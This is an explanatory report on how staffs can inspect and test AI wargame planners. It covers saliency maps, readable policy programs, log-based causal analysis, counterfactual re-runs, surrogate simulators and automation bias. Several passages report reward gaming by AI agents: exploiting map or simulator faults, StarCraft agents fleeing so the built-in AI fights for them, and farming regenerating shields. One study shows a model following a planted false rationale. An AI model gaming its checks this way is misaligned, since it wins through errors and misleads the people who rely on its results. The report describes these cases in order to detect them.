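One popular way to guess why a network chose an action is a saliency map, which colors the parts of the network's input that most affect its output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

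Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score on the screen. They altered that score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent played worse to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, so they were a poor guide to how the agent would behave. A colored map of Red's inputs can suggest which report to change first, but the analyst still has to change that report to test whether it affected Red's choice.

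It also matters how the analyst makes the change. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which would look like this for Red:

| Kind of change | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | A report contains a value that no scout could send | The network never trained on such input, so its response may mean little |
| Semantics-preserving | The whole map is mirrored, and the rear stays empty | None in principle: a planner that seeks the unguarded side should still find it |
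| Fat-hand | The two guards move from the front to the rear | Both reports change at once, so the analyst can't tell which one mattered |

All of this requires access to the planner, which a staff does not have if a contractor delivers a trace but keeps the software. Déletang and colleagues tried to answer a what-if question without such access. They had seen an unknown agent take a red pill in a room with one gate open, and asked whether it would have taken a red pill if the other gate had been open. They put the probability at 0.992, but only after training two reference agents, one that preferred red and one that preferred green, and assuming that the unknown agent was like one of them. A staff with a new planner has no such reference agents, so it should ask for a way to send altered reports to the planner as well as for the traces.

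When the planner is a language model, testers can also alter its written reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), one model followed a planted wrong rationale in 81.75% of 400 test cases.

### Replacing the network with a readable program

Developers can also remove the unreadable step by having software write the decision rule as a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). People first wrote a sketch, which limited the form a program could take. The software trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that fit the sketch and matched the network's actions as closely as possible.

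No program finished a lap when the search used only recordings of the network's driving. A half-finished program steers into situations that the network never gets into, so the recordings don't show what to do there. The software therefore let the program drive, recorded where it went, ran the network on those situations to see what it would have done, and added the results to the examples.

One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using two of the 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the center line, and 0.40 otherwise. Someone who wants to know why the car eased off can find the reason in the code, which lowers the target when the car leaves the center line.

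The program was slower than the network, by 13% on an easy track and 45% on a harder one. But it finished every time on four tracks that weren't used to train either one, while the network always crashed. That reliability may matter more than speed for a planner that will face new scenarios.

Later research has tried to reduce this drawback. Some methods train a weighted mixture of many programs and extract the most likely one at the end, which can discard parts the mixture relied on. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measured this loss on DoorKey, a task in which an agent needs a key to get through a door. The mixture scored 0.63 and the extracted program scored 0.32, but further training raised the program's score to 0.66.

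DiPRL avoids most of this loss by narrowing the mixture during training. It measures how spread out the mixture is by its entropy,

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the weight on the program of depth d (roughly, its number of nested conditions). H is zero when one program has all the weight. DiPRL penalizes a high H and adjusts the strength of the penalty as training proceeds, so that little remains to discard at the end. On DoorKey its program scored 0.95.

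The table compares readable programs with neural networks. The networks in Hu and colleagues' tests used PPO, a standard training method.

| Source | Task | Neural network | Readable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Easy track, lap time (lower is better) | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Verma and colleagues | Hard track, lap time (lower is better) | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Hu and colleagues | DoorKey, reward | 0.97 | 0.95 |
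| Hu and colleagues | Landing a spacecraft, reward | 283 | 260 |
| Hu and colleagues | Driving an underpowered car uphill, reward | −99 | −111 |
| Hu and colleagues | Four-legged robot in a maze, reward | −657 | 220 |

The program beat PPO by a large margin in the maze, but that win is less impressive because PPO is known to struggle on that task. On the tasks that PPO handles well, the program performed as well as PPO or slightly worse. Hu and colleagues also trained each method only three times per task.

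None of these tasks resembles a wargame. The closest evidence comes from MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. According to *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025), the strongest current methods for that game already use readable programs. The paper's system asks a language model for complete programs, cuts them into thousands of pieces and searches for good combinations. The pieces help even though the full programs are seldom strong. Readable rules therefore need not be a handicap in strategy games, at least in small ones.

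*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) comes closest to the design of Harradon and colleagues' policy program. A coding agent proposes the structure of a policy and leaves holes in it, and a search fills the holes with more code. Across 14 games, this combination did better than either the agent or the search alone. A developer could treat Red's planner the same way, keep all the human-written code and replace only the ACT inside `choose_axis()`. The search might then produce this invented rule:

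```python
if reports["front"] == "none seen":
    axis = "front"
else:
    axis = "rear"
```

Anyone reading the execution trace can see that the report on the rear is missing, a fault that took tests with several altered reports to find.

This works only if the program makes the decisions. If the network makes them and the program only imitates it, the program explains the choices on which the two agree and misleads about the rest. Hu and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference can be. They used an older method, VIPER, to copy the PPO networks into decision trees. The copy scored 0.55 on DoorKey, compared with the network's 0.97, and 164 on the spacecraft task, compared with 283. A copy that scores so much lower is often choosing different actions from the network.

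Readable code can also be hard to understand. DiPRL's whole program for balancing a pole on a cart is one line, which pushes left if −0.16 − 0.31f₀ − 2.1f₁ − 6.6f₂ − 2.3f₃ is above zero and right otherwise. The four variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Few people could predict the next push without a calculator. Hu and colleagues did not test whether people understand their programs, and they warn that users may over-trust a policy because its syntax is readable. Their programs also have no loops and no way to express sequences in time, which a plan to probe, wait and then strike might need.

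### Ruling out causes from the log

Even a clear rule for choosing the rear doesn't explain why the attack succeeded. Before running another simulation, the analyst can discard explanations that contradict the trace, and software can do some of this work.

*Automatic Causal Explanation Analysis for Combined Arms Training AAR* (Jensen, Chen and Nolan, 2005) describes software that looks for the causes of events in Marine Corps simulator exercises, in which a hundred or more people may coordinate artillery, aircraft and ground troops. One part of the system detects events from a prepared catalog, such as friendly tanks being within 1,000 meters of the target of an active artillery mission. Another part looks up the possible causes of that event and searches the records for evidence against each one.

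The fire direction officer may never have received clearance, or may have received it from someone without the authority to give it. The software searches the radio traffic for words such as "approved" and "cleared". It also checks who spoke and on which radio net, because these words don't always signal approval, as when an artilleryman asks "Is that mission approved?" The software then gives the instructor the causes it hasn't ruled out, with the matching recordings.

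An AI planner is easier to check in this way, since it logs function calls and nobody has to interpret speech. Take the earlier case in which `drop_old_reports()` deleted a scout's warning about an anti-tank team behind the command post, and suppose the team destroyed several of Red's tanks. Software could test four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
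| No scout saw the team | The observations include a sighting at 05:45 | Ruled out |
| The report arrived too late | It arrived before 06:10 | Ruled out |
| The network received the report and attacked anyway | The arguments of `choose_axis()` show "none seen" | Ruled out |
| The program lost the report along the way | Nothing contradicts it | Remains |

The developers would know where to look without re-running anything. But the method can find only causes that someone has listed, and it explains errors better than successes. Jensen and colleagues write that their system so far handles mainly procedural errors, and that they do not aim to prove causes statistically. When Red wins, there is usually no procedural error to trace. The empty rear, the speed of the attack and a lucky hit may all remain on the list, and choosing among them requires an experiment.

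### Re-running the battle with another choice

Comparing Red's win rates from the rear and the front across the thousands of saved runs can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of direction, because Red chose the direction itself. Suppose Blue is weak in half of the runs and strong in the other half. Red wins 70% of the time against a weak Blue and 30% against a strong one, whichever way it attacks. If Red attacks from the rear in 80% of the runs against a weak Blue and 20% of the runs against a strong one, and from the front in the rest, it will win 62% of its rear attacks and 38% of its frontal ones. The 24-point gap arises entirely because Red attacks from the rear more often when Blue is weak, since direction has no effect on its chance of winning.

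A counterfactual re-run removes this bias because the analyst sets the direction:

1. Restore the simulator and the planner to their state at 06:10.
2. Force that call of `choose_axis()` to return "rear" or "front".
3. Give the simulator a new random seed.
4. Let the planner make all its later choices as usual, and record who wins.
5. Repeat for both directions.

The result applies to a frontal attack carried out by this planner. If the network almost never chose the front in training, its training will have included little of what comes next, and the front may look worse than it would under a competent commander. Here the front had a probability of 0.41, so this shouldn't be a serious problem.

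Suppose the rear wins 22 of 40 runs and the front wins 19 of 40. That is 55% against 47.5%, a gap of 7.5 points in favor of the planner's choice. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 / 40) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +29 points. The rear may be much better than the front, or somewhat worse. Eighty battles have told the analyst almost nothing about which.

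The number of runs needed for each option depends on the win rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For win rates of 55% and 47.5%, n is about 700, so the comparison needs about 1,400 runs in total.

The number of runs needed falls with the square of the gap, so large effects take far fewer runs to detect. A gap of 20 points needs only about 95 runs for each option. The analyst should therefore ask Blue's planners beforehand how large a weakness would make them change the plan. If they would ignore a gap of 7.5 points, the analyst doesn't need to do 1,400 runs.

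Using the same random events for both options can also reduce the number of runs needed. If the simulator uses separate random sequences for different events, the analyst can run the rear and front options with the same weather, breakdowns and scouting results. If the two options then had different winners in only 20% of pairs, instead of the 50% expected with independent random events, fewer than 300 pairs would be enough. The reduction may be smaller in practice, since tanks on different roads fire different shots at different targets.

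Even a well-established gap shows only that attacking from the rear helped. To find out why it helped, the analyst has to change one condition at a time, for example by placing a Blue tank in the rear or by warning Blue's guards at 06:10. Each change is another experiment that needs its own runs. Testing many explanations also makes a false positive more likely. An analyst who tests 20 false explanations at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass, so it is best to write down the favored explanation before starting the runs.

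### A fast imitation of the simulator

Harradon and colleagues give run times that show what such an experiment might cost. One run takes 10,000 seconds in their simulator, or almost three hours. On a surrogate model, a learned imitation of the simulator, it takes 50 seconds. If Red's attack took as long as their scenario, the bill would be:

| Method | 1,400 runs |
|---|---|
| Simulator, one run at a time | About 162 days |
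| Simulator, 24 runs at once without slowing | About 7 days |
| Surrogate, one run at a time | About 19 hours |

These times make the surrogate 200 times as fast, but the paper elsewhere claims speed-ups of 100 and 1,000 times. At 100 times the simulator's speed, 1,400 runs would take about 39 hours, and at 1,000 times they would take about 4. Any of these speeds would allow experiments that few staffs would otherwise have time to run.

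A surrogate learns from examples of the simulator's behavior to predict results directly, skipping most of the slow, detailed calculation. Harradon and colleagues report an error of about 1%. This is small compared with a gap of 7.5 points, but a small overall error can hide a large one in the runs that matter. For example, a surrogate can predict thousands of uneventful movements almost perfectly and still get the ambush that decides the battle wrong.

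The surrogate is most likely to get rare events wrong, because it is trained on few examples of them. Suppose mines on the farm track stop the rear attack in 5% of the simulator's runs but never in the surrogate's. If Red wins 55% of its rear attacks on the surrogate, it would win only about 52% in the simulator (0.95 × 0.55). The missing mines would then account for more than a third of the 7.5-point gap. Running the surrogate another 10,000 times would reduce the random error in its estimate but would not correct for the missing mines.

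Training on the surrogate makes this worse because it rewards the planner for any attack that wins there, including attacks that win only because the surrogate leaves something out. Over many thousands of runs, the planner can learn to exploit the surrogate's mistakes. Red may prefer the farm track, for example, because it never encountered mines in training.

It makes sense to search with the fast surrogate and confirm the results in the slower full simulator. DARPA's *SCEPTER* program similarly explores courses of action quickly with simplified models, then evaluates the resulting strategies in trusted simulations. This doesn't test whether the simulator matches a real battle. For Red's attack, the analyst could play all 1,400 runs on the surrogate and then 48 from each direction in the full simulator, which would take about 11 hours with 24 running at once. Those 96 runs are too few to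 confirm a gap of 7.5 points. But if mines stop one rear attack in 20, there is a 91% chance that they will stop at least one of the 48 rear attacks, and the analyst can then check whether that ever happened on the surrogate.

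## Deciding how far to rely on an inspected plan

Every position, sighting and loss in a trace comes from the simulator's rules. Re-running a battle can therefore show that attacking from the rear helps Red in the simulator, but not that a real farm track would carry ten tanks. An officer who approves a plan after reading its traces also relies on those rules, usually without having seen them.

### Wins that depend on an error in the simulator

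A planner can learn to exploit an error in a simulator without detecting the error. Suppose the map file marks a marsh behind Blue's command post as firm ground. Early in training, Red's network picks directions almost at random, and in one run the tanks cross the marsh and win. Training then makes the choices that led to the win more likely, so more runs cross the marsh, and many of those win too. Eventually Red may take that route nearly every time. Training doesn't distinguish this route from a good flanking move because both earn the same reward.

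*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports that in early experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, a learning agent exploited a simulator fault that let armored units cross impassable terrain. The paper adds that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone carefully examines the trained agent's behavior. It doesn't say which of the two simulators had the fault or how much the agent gained from it. Still, the case is a good argument for the map replay, because an armor officer watching it would question the crossing at once.

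*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of similar surprises, two of them from a StarCraft II benchmark in which each unit has its own learning agent. Jakob Foerster recalls that his team's agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, so that the game's built-in AI took over and won the battles for them. The team had seen the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight.

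On a map, those units would seem to retreat and then fight fairly well. A decorated trace could reveal that the planner was not directing the fighting, because it would show the units firing while none of the planner's routines was running. This works only if the trace records which software issued each order.

In the other account, the agents were rewarded for damaging enemy shields, which grow back in this game. They let a weakened enemy's shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy. Agents can exploit surrogate models too. An agent trained inside a neural network's simulation of the game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing.

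An analyst can look for several signs of a simulator error. The examples are invented.

| Sign | Example in Red's trace | Possible innocent explanation | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tanks cover the 7 km farm track in five minutes, or 84 km/h | The log recorded the departure late | An armor officer or engineer |
| Supply | Red's tanks wait for 13 hours with engines running and use no fuel | The crews switched the engines off | A logistics officer |
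| Detection | Scouts identify six tanks at 4 km in thick fog | The scouts have thermal sights | An intelligence officer |
| Combat | One Red tank destroys five Blue tanks without loss in all 20 re-runs | Blue's tanks were facing the other way | A gunnery specialist |

The person who notices a sign of an error often can't tell whether the simulator, the log or the planner is at fault. A simulator engineer can find out by placing a tank beside the marsh and ordering it across by hand, without the planner. If the tank crosses, the engineer corrects the map and the analyst re-runs Red's plan. If Red's win rate falls sharply, the plan depended on the error. Someone then has to retrain Red's planner on the corrected map and read the new runs, because the new plan may depend on a different error.

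### A game as a stand-in for an operation

Some errors don't cause an odd event in any run. For example, a simulator that makes every Blue tank slightly too fragile will produce thousands of traces that all look reasonable.

Operation TigerClaw, the scenario used to test COA-GPT, carries this risk because it runs in a commercial game, StarCraft II. Goecks and colleagues loosely copied the real terrain onto the game's largest map and gave the game's science-fiction units military symbols. The "siege tank" represented armor, the "Banshee" aviation and the "Hellion" mechanized infantry. They took speeds from the operations order, and weapon ranges from open sources, scaled to the map.

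Goecks and colleagues had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, and they chose values that would keep the battle challenging for both sides. That is sensible for training an agent, but the losses in a trace partly reflect this choice. Most units also had only one weapon, whereas a real company has several. They say that making the units more accurate would require help from wargaming experts.

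Goodman and colleagues compared games used in AI research with wargames on 14 features. StarCraft II resembled a wargame more than chess, Go or old Atari games did, although the Atari games were better models of how a wargame is won and how much its scenarios vary. Goodman and colleagues conclude that none of these games is directly relevant to real wargames, which themselves simplify war.

Some findings from such a game deserve more trust than others. If two columns jam at one bridge in every run, the cause is probably the road layout and the order of march, which a staff can check on its own map. A finding that the force would lose six companies rather than nine deserves very little trust, because it depends on the estimated damage values.

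When a plan relies on an estimate that somebody guessed, such as the damage Blue's guns do, an analyst can measure how much the result depends on it by changing the estimate and rerunning the simulation. Suppose Red wins 60 of 100 runs. If it still wins 57 when Blue's guns do 20% more damage and 64 when they do 20% less, the estimate hardly matters. If the results are 25 and 90, Red's success depends heavily on the estimate.

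Running a plan in a second simulator is another way to check it. Goecks and colleagues also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a planning tool designed for military use. There, a commander trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of 0.4 Blue units per battle, while one following doctrinal rules lost about 4. The trained commander fought with its most lethal units, equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept vulnerable ones out of contact, a strategy an officer could recognize and defend. But they trained a separate agent in each simulator, so the result doesn't show that a plan that wins in one would win in the other. A plan that won in both could not depend on an error found in only one, although simulators built from the same data may share errors.

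Users also need to know a tool's limits when they use it. In *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019), 52 Norwegian cadets in 17 small groups planned one battalion operation by traditional methods and another with a prototype called SWAP. The cadets soon relied on its output. One group's briefing listed high losses among the engineers, "based on simulation", as a weakness of a course of action.

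SWAP's tool for finding vantage points considered only the height of the ground, so it could recommend a position where trees block the view. Its route planner gave the travel time for a single tank, and users had to add time for a whole unit. Most of the feedback supported stating the limits of the simulation models explicitly. The best place to state them is next to the result, because few officers will open a technical manual during a two-hour planning session.

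### Trusting the planner too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the system's advice even when the evidence favors it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a form of automation bias called "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which a leader assumes a quick answer has already been checked and moves on.

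*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been through "extensive testing" or was still being tested.

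| Source of the advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The overall rates in the paper's summary tables are higher, at 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public. Changing an answer could be correct, since half of the advice could be right, so Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias separately. They defined it as switching to wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see the correct answer for themselves. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make that error.

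Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but note that they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. If skill is the explanation, knowledge of tactics and terrain would be at least as important for a planning staff as knowledge of AI.

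The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a well-tested source more would normally be reasonable. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring label. A planning tool that displays the word "validated" on its first screen could have the same effect.

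*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found the opposite problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations.

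The two studies are compatible. People may be more careful when the stakes are high, and the Israeli participants were considering strikes that would kill civilians, while misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Neither task resembles approving a plan, which takes hours and has no single correct answer.

Reduced aversion is good news only if people still reject bad advice. Suppose officers review 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, and accept 60% of each kind. They approve 48 sound plans and 12 flawed ones. Two kinds of explanation could each raise the number of sound plans they approve to 64:

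| | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Explanation that makes every plan more convincing | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Explanation that helps officers find flaws | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

A study that reported only how often officers accepted the planner's advice would count both explanations as successes and rate the first one higher. An animated map and a tidy timeline could easily have the same effect as the first explanation, because they make any plan look carefully considered.

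Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People are therefore less likely to read an AI planner's next plan properly if its last 40 were right.

### Time and a reason to disagree

Kahn and colleagues summarize research on automation bias suggesting that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The controlled test of AAR/AI is consistent with this research. Reviewers who had to answer set questions found 23% of the known faults, compared with 8% for the others, but they took longer.

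Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes training officers with simulation-supported exercises that include mandatory pauses for reflection. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real difficulty, since a staff that can simulate a plan in minutes will feel pressure to decide in minutes. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the problem lies in institutions more than in software. If commanders reward speed, their staffs will treat judgment as a delay. Scheduled pauses won't achieve much in a headquarters that blames officers who object for slowing everyone down.

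A staff could assign two officers to question the planner's recommendation. One would write down a preferred COA before seeing the planner's, and the other would have an hour to argue against the recommendation using the traces. The commander could check whether this works by occasionally inserting a plan with a known flaw, such as a route across a marsh, and counting how often the staff catches it. The test should also include sound plans, because a staff that rejects everything would also catch every flaw.

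### What official rules ask for

In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". This means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was developed and used, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle, "explainability and traceability". Both are broad, and neither lists what a planner should record during a simulated run. Either may have changed since, so a staff should confirm the current wording before claiming to comply with it.

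Two international texts address over-reliance. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", as quoted by Kahn and colleagues. A provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Because those talks concern weapons, the text may not cover a planning tool.

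A record that satisfies an auditor can be useless to a planning officer, because the two need different information. For the attack at 06:10, an auditor needs to know which software version produced the plan, who approved it and when, and whether anyone has altered the file since. A planning officer needs to know what the scouts had reported and how close Red came to attacking from the front. The auditor's log has to be complete and protected from editing, even if nobody reads most of it, while the officer's view has to leave most of that detail out. Each view should link back to the protected log, so that a reader who doubts a summary can open the original entry.

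Goodman and colleagues consider explainability desirable rather than essential in AI for wargames. That is fair when the planner only suggests tactics for people to try out, but harder to accept when an officer has to answer for the casualties.

Investigators will also want to know what the staff did, so the log should record which runs they opened, who objected, and what answer the objectors got. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible-AI officer to document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. If one staff discovers that the simulator lets tanks cross the marsh, other staffs using it need to know.

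### A checklist for the approving officer

The officer who approves the plan will rarely have time to read a trace, but can ask four questions of the analysts who did. The first two are about the runs they read and the claims they tested, and they can answer these from their notes. The other two are about things missing from the traces, so the staff has to look for the answers elsewhere.

Branches that nobody simulated are easy to overlook. War on the Rocks warns that AI-supported work can narrow the options long before a commander knows that anyone has made a choice. In the attack on the command post, a programmer made such a choice by leaving helicopters out of Red's options. The staff should check both the policy program and the simulator's list of units for such gaps.

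A plan's largest assumption is often how the opponent will behave. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found in a wargame on Arctic defense that off-the-shelf AI models tended to play the Russian side too rationally, even when prompted with Russian priorities. This can understate the influence of a leader's psychology and domestic politics. Another article in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about human behavior in war.

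Relying on a plan also means assuming that the planner's information is reliable, and a real enemy would try to corrupt it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) notes that agents' earlier successes in simulated wargames came in tests where nobody had corrupted their information.

In this invented example, Blue's staff has read Red's winning runs and proposes keeping two tanks at the rear when the reserve leaves.

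| Question | Answer from Blue's staff |
|---|---|
| Which runs did you read? | Nine of 3,000 against the old plan, including three losses, and four against the new one. Two officers read each run |
| Which claims did you test? | With two tanks at the rear, Red's win rate fell from 55% to 30% over 100 runs of each plan. We did not test whether Red's probe draws the reserve forward |
| Which branches did nobody simulate? | A helicopter raid, an attack from both sides at once, and the loss of Blue's radios |
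| Which assumptions rest on the simulator? | The marsh is impassable, the farm track has no mines, the damage values are right, and Red's reports are accurate |

The officer has options besides approving or rejecting this plan. An engineer can walk the edge of the marsh that afternoon, and the staff can play the helicopter raid by hand on a map. The damage values will still be estimates when the order goes out, so the officer might keep one more platoon in reserve than Blue needed in the simulator.
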